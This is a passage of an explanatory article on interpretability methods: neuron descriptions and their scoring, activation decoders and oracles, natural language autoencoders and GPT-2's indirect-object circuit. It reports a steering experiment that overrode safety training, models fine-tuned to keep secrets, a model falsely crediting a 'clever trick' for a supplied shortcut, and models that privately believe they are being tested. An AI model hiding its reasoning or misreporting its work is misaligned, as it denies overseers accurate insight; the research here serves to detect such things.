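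A commenter on the letter from Transluce's founders reported a similar case. When asked "How many rs are in berry?", Llama answered "zero", and Monitor showed neurons connected with currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" stands for rupees. After the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered that there are two.

Suppressing neurons is an intervention, so a changed answer is evidence that the neurons as a group influence it. But the explanation that they do so because they represent Bible verses or dates also depends on the descriptions being right. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. If such neurons also help to represent the order of numbers with a full stop between them, suppressing them could correct the answer even if Bible verses had nothing to do with the error.

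The descriptions are also weakest where they matter most for Monitor. Choi and colleagues based them on the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly, but observed that the neurons with the most influence on an answer often have more moderate activations, which the descriptions might not cover.

The result has two other possible explanations. A user who tries several groups of neurons may find one that changes a close decision by chance, so researchers should also suppress random groups that disturb the model equally. Suppression might also make the model favour whichever number comes first in the question, or the one with fewer digits. To check this, researchers would need to test many pairs of numbers in both orders, including pairs such as 9.8 and 9.91, where the longer number is larger. Questions about chapters, dates or software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.8, would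 be an even better test. If the suppressed neurons carry that ordering, the model should start to get those questions wrong.

### High scores and frequent errors

By September 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere had already tested OpenAI's best descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, and treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

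To find cases where a neuron should be active but isn't, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the neuron's description and put each into a sentence. To find activity that the description doesn't cover, they searched a large body of text for phrases that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fit the description.

On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that its description covered (*precision*), and the description covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron (*recall*). For example, a neuron described with "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one test sentence. Any activation above zero counted, even a weak one, so some of the activity that the descriptions missed may be unimportant. But descriptions assigned to random neurons had an F1 score of zero, compared with 0.56 for the real ones, which shows that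 the descriptions contained information about their neurons.

Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions could score so well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The excerpts with the highest activations all contain "2000", so the error can only show in the five random ones. If a share *q* of all texts contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

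1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ ≈ 5*q*.

With one text in 1,000, this probability is about 0.5%, so the description would get a perfect score 99.5% of the time. Precision reveals the error because the researchers deliberately write sentences with "2001". Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between OpenAI's score and the F1 score was −0.1. All 300 had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. Still, within that range, a score of 0.95 was no more reason to trust a description than a score of 0.8.

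Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses a neuron to represent the concept in the neuron's description. For a neuron described with "years", they would take a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is", and replace the neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt with another year. If the neuron represents the year, the model's answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the model uses the neurons they tested in this way.

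That test is demanding because it requires one neuron to represent a concept that the model may spread over hundreds. Another of their results suggests that the model does spread concepts out. A probe trained to recognise a concept from the 16 neurons whose descriptions fitted it best had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons. The negative result therefore counts strongly against editing a single neuron because of its label, but less against Monitor, where users change whole groups of neurons.

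Descriptions can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, so a description may itself need to be explained.

### What a feature does to the output

OpenAI's researchers knew that their descriptions covered only the text that activates a neuron. Their example was a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal to later layers that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences.

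*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it matters to describe a feature's effect on the model's output as well as the text that activates it. One feature in the study is active mainly on text about business and competition, but strengthening it makes the model write about war, which a description of the activating text alone would leave out. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

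Two tests score the descriptions of neurons and of sparse-autoencoder features. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, the model being studied writes text while the feature is held at a high value, then does the same for two random features. A judge reads the description and picks the matching set of texts from the three, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

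They compared three sources of evidence for a description:

- *MaxAct* uses exemplars, as OpenAI and Transluce do.
- *VocabProj* multiplies the feature's direction by the model's final matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a value. The explainer then reads the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most.
- *TokenChange* forces the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens become more or less likely.

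MaxAct did better on the input test, and the other two did better on the output test, often by large margins. Transluce's descriptions also did well on the input test, passing it for 89.8% of Llama's neurons, compared with 85.6% for simpler MaxAct descriptions and 71.2% for VocabProj. This result is useful independent support for choosing the best of many descriptions. But Transluce's descriptions did worse than the output-based ones at predicting what the neurons make the model write.

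In the output test, even the better methods were right only about 45–50% of the time for features in the neuron part of a layer, compared with about 66% for features of the activations that pass between layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the neuron part of a single layer is harder to steer with because it changes the activations only gradually.

The input test can also pass a description that is too broad. "The word 'stop'" would probably pass for the "don't stop" neuron, because some of the five sentences would contain "don't stop" and none of the neutral ones would. The output test measures a feature's effect when a researcher sets it to an unusually high value, which may differ from its effect in ordinary use.

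Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence usually produced the best results on both tests. In a sample of 100 autoencoder features, the descriptions from exemplars and from VocabProj were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for only 13%. For the rest, one description was more general than the other, or the two covered different but compatible aspects of the feature.

VocabProj needs no exemplars, so researchers can use it on "dead" features, for which nobody has found an activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the promoted and suppressed tokens, and activated 62% of the dead features between layers and 9% of those in the layers' neurons. Most of these prompts consisted of the start-of-text marker and a single token. The results show that the features can activate, but it is less clear whether they play a part in ordinary text. Output-based descriptions also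 work poorly for anything that words cannot easily express, such as a token's position in the text.

### Cheaper scores

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which is expensive, and EleutherAI objected that it favours broad descriptions. A simulator that marks "stop" in every context can still get a high correlation. The group's open-source pipeline, delphi, instead treats a description as a classifier with its own precision and recall, and includes two simpler tests:

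- In *detection*, a language model reads the description and an excerpt, and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- In *fuzzing*, some of the tokens are marked, and the model answers whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Detection takes less compute because it needs only one answer per excerpt. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that fuzzing is more sensitive to whether the description identifies the right tokens. Delphi can also evaluate a feature without a description. One of the scorers from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) shows a judge several excerpts that activate a feature and one that does not, and asks for the odd one out. If the judge cannot find it, a short description of the feature is unlikely to work.

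Detection and fuzzing do not measure a feature's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite work by Paulo and co-authors in which several scores based on activating text correlated negatively with a score based on interventions. A researcher who chooses features by their detection scores could therefore pick ones that are worse for steering.

### Scoring without reading the description

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a troubling problem with the excerpts used for scoring. It examined fuzzing tests for 500 random autoencoder features of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share descriptions of features. Neuronpedia's software had cut each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91.3% of these excerpts.

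Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating excerpts, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. The stored tests do not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. When Chen instead placed the marks in the non-activating excerpts at random, the rule scored 0.880, and its advantage was no longer statistically significant. However, a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their position, reached 0.969.

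OpenAI's simulation score has a similar weakness because it mixes excerpts with high activations and random ones. Suppose there are ten excerpts of ten tokens each, and a neuron is fully active on two tokens in each of five excerpts and inactive in the rest. Predicting 1 for every token in the active excerpts and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations, even though it doesn't identify which tokens activate the neuron. Chen tested 400 of OpenAI's neurons and found that predicting activity throughout the first five excerpts, which are always the most active ones, scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, so it looks somewhat better than it would on new data. He did not examine Transluce's scores, but they also mix strongly activating and random excerpts.

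Language models do not necessarily use this shortcut. In the few stored tests where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely made the same mistake. Chen also cut excerpts from ordinary text at random places and ran simulations for 49 features with Jev, a commercial model. The average score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features. An open simulator with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. The descriptions therefore help predict activations, but a score means little unless researchers also report the score of a rule that ignores the description.

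*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that choices such as which texts to use affect the scores more than the autoencoder's design does, and can change which features rank highest. Chen also cites work by Heap and co-authors showing that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can score well. Such a transformer has learned nothing, so a high score may reflect patterns in the text rather than a concept the model learned in training.

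### More precise descriptions and harder tests

Two methods gave different descriptions of the same feature on Neuronpedia. One described it as "databases and data collection", and the other as responding to sentences that list what a resource contains, with verbs such as "includes". Ordinary excerpts about databases would fit both descriptions. To choose between them, a researcher needs to test the feature on a sentence that mentions a database without listing anything, and on one that lists the contents of something else.

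Some systems let a language model run such experiments. Bau Lab's course page *Automated Interpretability* describes MAIA, which Schwettmann helped to lead before Transluce. MAIA studies neurons in vision models by proposing images, observing the activations and using the results to plan new tests. *NeuronScope* (2026) applies a similar loop to language models and allows a neuron to have more than one description. Several language models break a broad description into simpler parts, group these into separate meanings, and revise each one according to the neuron's activations. A polysemantic neuron can then have, for example, one description for cats and another for tax law.

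The tests have also become stricter. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models each described autoencoder features and tested the other's descriptions. The model writing a description read excerpts from every quarter of the feature's activation range as well as those that activated it most strongly, which addresses a limitation that Choi and colleagues had acknowledged. The test excerpts came from separate articles. Some were random, and in others the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active. A broad description such as "the word 'stop'" is much more likely to fail on the second kind.

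## Training a language model to answer questions about activations

A neuron description covers one neuron, but a model's state is spread over thousands of them. A probe such as CCS reads a whole activation but answers only one yes-or-no question. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a language model to take activations as input and answer open-ended questions about them. They released the paper in December 2024 and revised it for ICLR in 2026.

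Earlier systems, such as SelfIE and Patchscopes, inserted activations into a copy of the model that had not been trained to interpret them. These systems were often brittle because the copy had never received such vectors as input. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the copy to answer questions about the activations, which makes it an *activation decoder*.

### How the decoder learns

The decoder needs examples of activations paired with questions and correct answers. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the text for these in three steps:

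1. It wrote instructions that ask a model to pursue a goal, adopt a persona or use a given piece of information.
2. It expanded each instruction into a short dialogue, with a user's message (the *stimulus*) that does not mention the instruction and a reply that follows it.
3. It wrote questions and answers about how a model with that instruction behaves.

This produced 16,732 examples. In one of them, the instruction asks for "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", and the user then mentions being hesitant about setting ambitious goals. One question is how the model will talk about past difficulties. The correct answer is that it will describe them with an air of superiority, as if overcoming them had been easy. Training on this example works as follows:

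1. The target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reads the instruction and the user's message.
2. Software records the activations at layer 15 for the message and leaves out those for the instruction.
3. The decoder, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives these activations at layer 0, followed by the question.
4. Training adjusts a small set of extra weights in the decoder so that the correct answer becomes more likely.

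If *A* stands for the activations, *q* for the question and *y*₁, …, *yₙ* for the tokens of the correct answer, training minimises

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *A*, *q*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ₋₁*).

The second step matters because the activation at "hubris" still contains much information about the word itself, which a decoder could learn to copy. The activations for the message contain information about the instruction only because attention heads have carried it forward. In other examples, the decoder receives the instruction's activations, or those of the message and the reply.

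The labels describe how a model would behave if it obeyed the instruction, but nothing checks whether Llama represents hubris while it reads the message. If Llama ignored an instruction, the decoder would still learn to report that instruction.

### What the decoder could read

To test the decoder, Pan and colleagues told the target model to pretend to be a famous person or fictional character and gave it five ordinary requests. The decoder received only the activations for the user's messages, and GPT-4 then chose the most likely persona based on the decoder's answer. For comparison, GPT-4 tried to identify the persona from the full text of the dialogue, without the hidden instruction. The decoder did better by 2.7 percentage points on 25 varied personas and by 18.7 points on 25 scientists. In one dialogue, the replies fitted both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and only the decoder's answer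 pointed clearly to Shannon.

Accuracy on the scientists rose with the size of the target model and decoder, from 12% at 1 billion parameters to 88% at 3 billion and 92% at 8 billion.

In another test, the decoder received the activations for a phrase such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and answered a question about its subject, for example which currency the country uses. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over the first 15 layers:

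| Question | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| A food's country | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| An athlete's position | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| An athlete's sport | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| A product's company | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| A star's constellation | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |
| *Mean* | *38.2* | *32.2* | *70.4* |

The decoder beat the probes on five of the six questions, although the probes had training data for each task and the decoder did not. But the decoder is itself a language model. If it recovers the word "Italy" from the activations, it can supply "euro" from what it learned in training, whether or not the target model has represented Italy's currency. The persona test has the same problem, because the hidden instruction contains the persona's name.

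A decoder can answer questions about an activation by reconstructing the text around it and answering from that text, as any reader could. Researchers call this *text inversion*. It is useful for uncovering a hidden prompt, but it reveals nothing about the model beyond the text the model has processed.

A decoder may also invent its answer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since nobody knows the true content of an activation. They argue that a decoder that only hallucinated could not do well on the reading tests or steer the target model. That is a good argument that the decoder does not always invent its answers, but it does not help a user tell whether a particular answer is a guess.

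### Steering with the decoder's gradient

The decoder computes the probability of an answer from the activations, so researchers can also calculate how to change the activations to make a chosen answer more likely. The direction of change is the gradient

*g* = ∇_A log *p*(answer | *A*, question).

To make a model less biased, for example, one could pose the question of whether the activation is biased and choose "No" as the answer. Repeated small steps along *g* move the activations towards a state that the decoder would describe as unbiased. In practice, Pan and colleagues use the gradient to update the target model's weights, so the result is a fine-tuned model.

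They tested this on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in whether they express a stereotype. For a model with no preference, the two sentences of a pair would be equally likely. RepE is an existing method that steers along a direction in activation space, and DPO trains the model to favour one text over another:

| Method | Average gap in log-likelihood | Pairs in which the stereotype is more likely |
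|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.05 | 64.3% |
| Asking the model to be unbiased | 3.95 | 67.9% |
| RepE | 4.38 | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased sentences | 4.61 | 64.5% |
| DPO | 3.82 | 61.7% |
| LatentQA decoder | 3.70 | 60.9% |

The decoder gave the best result on both measures and was the only method to reduce both by a statistically significant amount. But the improvement was small, and DPO's results were within the margin of error of the decoder's.

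The effect was much larger when Pan and colleagues steered the model towards being a rogue biologist, chemist or hacker. The steered model gave harmful responses to all 30 harmful requests and to 87% of 30 harmless ones, while the unsteered model gave none. The experiment shows that the gradient can override safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning might do so too, but the experiment compared the steered model only with the unsteered one.

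Steering gives better evidence than reading does that the decoder's words correspond to something in the target model, because steering changes the model's behaviour in the direction the words describe. But steering with the gradient can still work even if the decoder's description of the model's original state was wrong.

### Reading simple facts with propositional probes

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a system at Berkeley that extracts facts from a model's activations. It can only choose from fixed lists, so it cannot invent a fluent story. Given the activations for "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", it outputs LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

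One probe detects names, and others detect countries, occupations and foods. Each value, such as "Laos", has its own direction in activation space. At every token, the probe picks the value whose direction has the highest dot product with the activation, or no value if no dot product exceeds a threshold.

The system must then work out who lives where. According to earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, the activation at a name or an attribute is roughly the sum of a part that represents the word and a part that links it to its partner. The linking parts for "Alice" and "Laos" match, and so do those for "Bob" and "Peru". To find the directions that carry these links, Feng and colleagues did the following:

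1. They shifted the activations for both names and both countries until the links were indistinguishable. The model could then only guess between the countries, with a 50% chance of being right.
2. They looked for a small shift *x* to a name and a small shift *y* to a country that together raise the probability *F*(*x*, *y*) of the correct answer.
3. They computed the matrix of second derivatives *H* = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ*F* and kept its 50 strongest directions out of 5,120.

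When the researchers swapped the parts of two names' activations that lie along these directions, the model answered as if the two people had exchanged countries. The directions therefore affect how the model connects names with attributes. The probes assign each attribute to the name whose activation is most similar along these directions.

The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences about two people, with six facts in each text, and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They also made the model, Tulu-2-13b, answer wrongly, either by adding the instruction "Always answer the opposite" or by fine-tuning it to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The scores below are Jaccard indices, the number of correct facts in the output divided by the number of distinct facts in the output and the correct list combined:

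| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, told to answer the opposite | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

A system that finds every attribute but assigns the names at random would get three of the six facts right on average, for an index of about 0.33. The probes did much better, even when the model's answers were wrong. They got all six facts right for 55% of the stories and for only 9% of the Spanish texts after fine-tuning.

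The fine-tuned model is the more interesting case, because a model that is told to answer the opposite and does so is following instructions. The fine-tuned model's activations still represented most of the facts it got wrong. In a test on gender stereotypes about occupations, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, so some of the bias seems to arise when the model links a person to a gender, before it produces an answer.

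The probes are harder to mislead than a decoder, but they cover only relations chosen in advance and a few dozen values per list. When the text included three people, the similarity measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third.

### Activation oracles and facts that are not in the text

The best way to rule out text inversion is to ask about something the text does not contain. Researchers can fine-tune a fact into a model's weights, give the model a prompt that doesn't mention it, and check whether a decoder can recover the fact from the activations. In one such test, the model had learned biographies of fictional people and the prompt contained only a name. According to *Activation Oracles*, Li and co-authors found that LatentQA models did not do significantly better than chance on this test.

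*Activation Oracles*, by Adam Karvonen and co-authors at several organisations, including Anthropic, credits LatentQA with both the task and the basic method. It trains the decoder on about a million examples of three kinds: the LatentQA questions, yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task that needs no labels. In that task, the decoder receives up to 20 consecutive activations and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The researchers add each activation *v* to the decoder's own activation *h* at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

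*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖.

They trained the oracles only on activations from the original models and then applied them to fine-tuned copies. On their own version of the biography test, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for the open models, and was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of this knowledge. But the knowledge may not have been clearly present in the activations, because the same models did little better than chance when the questions were rephrased as yes-or-no questions.

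Other tests used models trained to keep a secret. In the Taboo test, each of 20 models gives hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, the models follow a hidden instruction, and the oracle's accuracy was 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. The instruction is in the prompt, in an encoding that anyone can reverse, so this test is weaker evidence against text inversion. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracles matched or beat the best method without access to internals, which starts a sentence such as "The secret is…" and lets the model complete it.

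These results show that a decoder can do more than reconstruct text, but also that it is often wrong. *Activation Oracles* acknowledges that the decoders answer even when their confidence is low.

### Vague answers, guesses and agreement between samples

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blame part of the problem on the LatentQA data. They argue that the activations often do not contain the answers to the dataset's questions, so training on it rewards guessing. The questions are also about the prompt rather than the model's own reasoning.

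To make the replacement data, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. Claude chose questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations. On the researchers' benchmark, this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Together with other changes, such as using activations from five layers instead of one, it raised the score to 0.435. The score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

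Some apparent failures came from how researchers measured accuracy. An oracle used to detect flattery in a model's reasoning was right 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No". But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when flattery was present, and its AUROC was 0.83.

Bauer and colleagues also compared an oracle with a model that saw only the text, asking each why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the activations for the last 50 tokens. The latter score was higher than Qwen3-8B's when it read the text. In many other settings, they found that reading the model's written reasoning leads to the same insight.

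Sampling several answers to the same question helps identify guesses. On a Taboo test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of items had an accepted answer. The filter therefore discarded about three in five of the answers that would have been correct. It also cannot catch mistakes that the oracle makes consistently.

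### Passing the answer through a list of concepts

Transluce's approach makes it possible to inspect what an answer was based on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put an encoder between the activations and the decoder. For each activation *a* it computes

*a*′ = *W*_emb TopK(*W*_enc *a* + *b*),

where TopK keeps the largest 16 of 32,768 numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each number is the strength of one concept. The decoder receives only *a*′, and the encoder never receives the question, so it has to choose concepts that are useful for many questions.

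Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The target model read two consecutive 16-token passages, and the decoder predicted the next 16 tokens from the concepts active in the second passage. They then trained the decoder alone to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user. They described each concept with Transluce's existing pipeline for describing neurons.

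The system answered questions about a user's age and gender roughly as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. On prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, it recognised the harmful content more often on average than LatentQA or the target model. But performance on one type of trick more than tripled when the researchers removed the encoder, so the 16 concepts had left out important information.

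In another test, the user's message contained the answer to a question about prime numbers and called it a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards, the target model tended to answer that it had used a clever trick, while the decoders usually mentioned the shortcut. The researchers had confirmed that the model could not answer the question without the shortcut, so the decoders were right. But because the shortcut was in the message, a decoder could have recovered it by text inversion without detecting that the model had used it.

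The list of active concepts can support a surprising answer from the decoder. When the target model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, whereas the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of the 50 requests, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. That description also includes full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on a lot of text. To support the claim about liability, researchers would have to show that the concept is less active on harmless requests. The agreement between concepts and answers is more convincing for comparisons such as 9.9 and 9.11, where concepts related to dates were active over 90% of the time and earlier experiments had linked date neurons to errors in these comparisons.

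Vincent Huang and Steinhardt also worked with Belinda Li and others on *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained a model on examples with known answers, such as descriptions of its own sparse-autoencoder features and the effects of replacing some of its activations. According to *Activation Oracles*, they found that models explain their own computations better than a different model can, which is a reason to build the decoder from the target model, as Pan and colleagues did.

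### Rebuilding an activation from its description

All these decoders need some training data for which researchers already know the answer. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method from Anthropic that avoids this. A *verbalizer* turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and a *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the target model. Training minimises the average squared error

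‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²,

where AR(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation, and penalised large departures from its earlier way of writing. They measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It was 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6–0.8 after full training.

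Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a private code between the two models by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation, though some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. AI agents that used the descriptions to investigate a deliberately misaligned model found the cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools.

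The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might name a source that the text does not mention. This false claim may still help the reconstructor because it evokes the right subject. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used to identify which claims in a description are true. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check claims about the text this way, but not claims about what the model was thinking.

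### What the descriptions add to the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of informativeness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues more generally that, under its definition, a monitor that reads activations can only outperform one that reads the transcript on information that the activations reveal and the input does not, such as secrets fine-tuned into a model.

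Readers can miss information in a text, though. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify hidden attributes, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the text, so the activations contained information that the model did not use when asked directly.

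*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. This revealed the secret word for most Taboo models, which are fine-tuned to keep a word secret. It could also reveal the purpose of fine-tuning before the model had generated any tokens. On models fine-tuned to be misaligned in a narrow way, it did better than a method without access to internals but worse than the best methods for comparing models.

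An intervention can test whether a description captures something the model uses. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the rhyme with a word such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The edit could have worked simply by promoting the word "mouse". In a better test, the prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers.

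The most important claim for safety is that the descriptions reveal when a model believes it is being tested but does not say so. Nobody can observe that belief directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks, or of a benchmark's format, would change in the same way. Researchers could separate these explanations by using real conversations that look artificial and tests that look ordinary, and telling the model which is which.

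## Hand-built circuits compared with automated description

A written description of an activation does not explain how the model computed it or what later layers do with it. To answer those questions, researchers trace *circuits*, subgraphs of a network's components that they claim carry out a particular behaviour. Steinhardt has worked on both approaches. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which he wrote with four colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit it describes has become the most studied in a language model.

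### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the *logit difference*, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the other name. A logit is the score a language model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about *e*³·⁵⁶ ≈ 35 times as likely as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

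A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes:

| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
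| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so also detect the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers stop working |

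They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they call *path patching*. To test whether head A directly affects head B, they would:

1. run the model on the original sentence, and on a version with three unrelated names;
2. run the original sentence again, but give B the output that A produced for the other version, while the attention heads between them keep their original outputs;
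3. let the rest of the model recompute, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

A large fall means the information A passes to B matters. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the output and found three name movers. They then looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, found four S-inhibition heads, and worked back from those to the heads that detect the repetition.

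To test these roles, the researchers calculated what a name mover head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most likely next tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads help the model avoid the repeated name by passing on both the name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

To the researchers' surprise, disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over.

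### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replace the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This average preserves what the sentences have in common, such as their grammar, but removes information about which name to output. *Faithfulness* requires the circuit's average logit difference, *F*(*C*), to be close to the whole model's, *F*(*M*). The gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| was 0.46, so the circuit's average logit difference was 87% of the model's 3.56.

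A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits that can each do the task. Either one alone would pass the test. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same set of components *K*:

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| should be small for every *K* in *C*.

Wang and colleagues could not test every set *K* because there are far too many. The difference was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they built up *K* one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets built this way mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain most of them.

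*Minimality* requires every component to matter. For each component *v*, there must be some set *K* such that removing *v* in addition to *K* clearly changes *F*. All the components passed, but for some the change was only about 1% of the model's score.

The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But it failed the completeness tests that removed random sets or whole classes of heads, which the full circuit had passed. The two circuits did about equally badly on the hardest sets.

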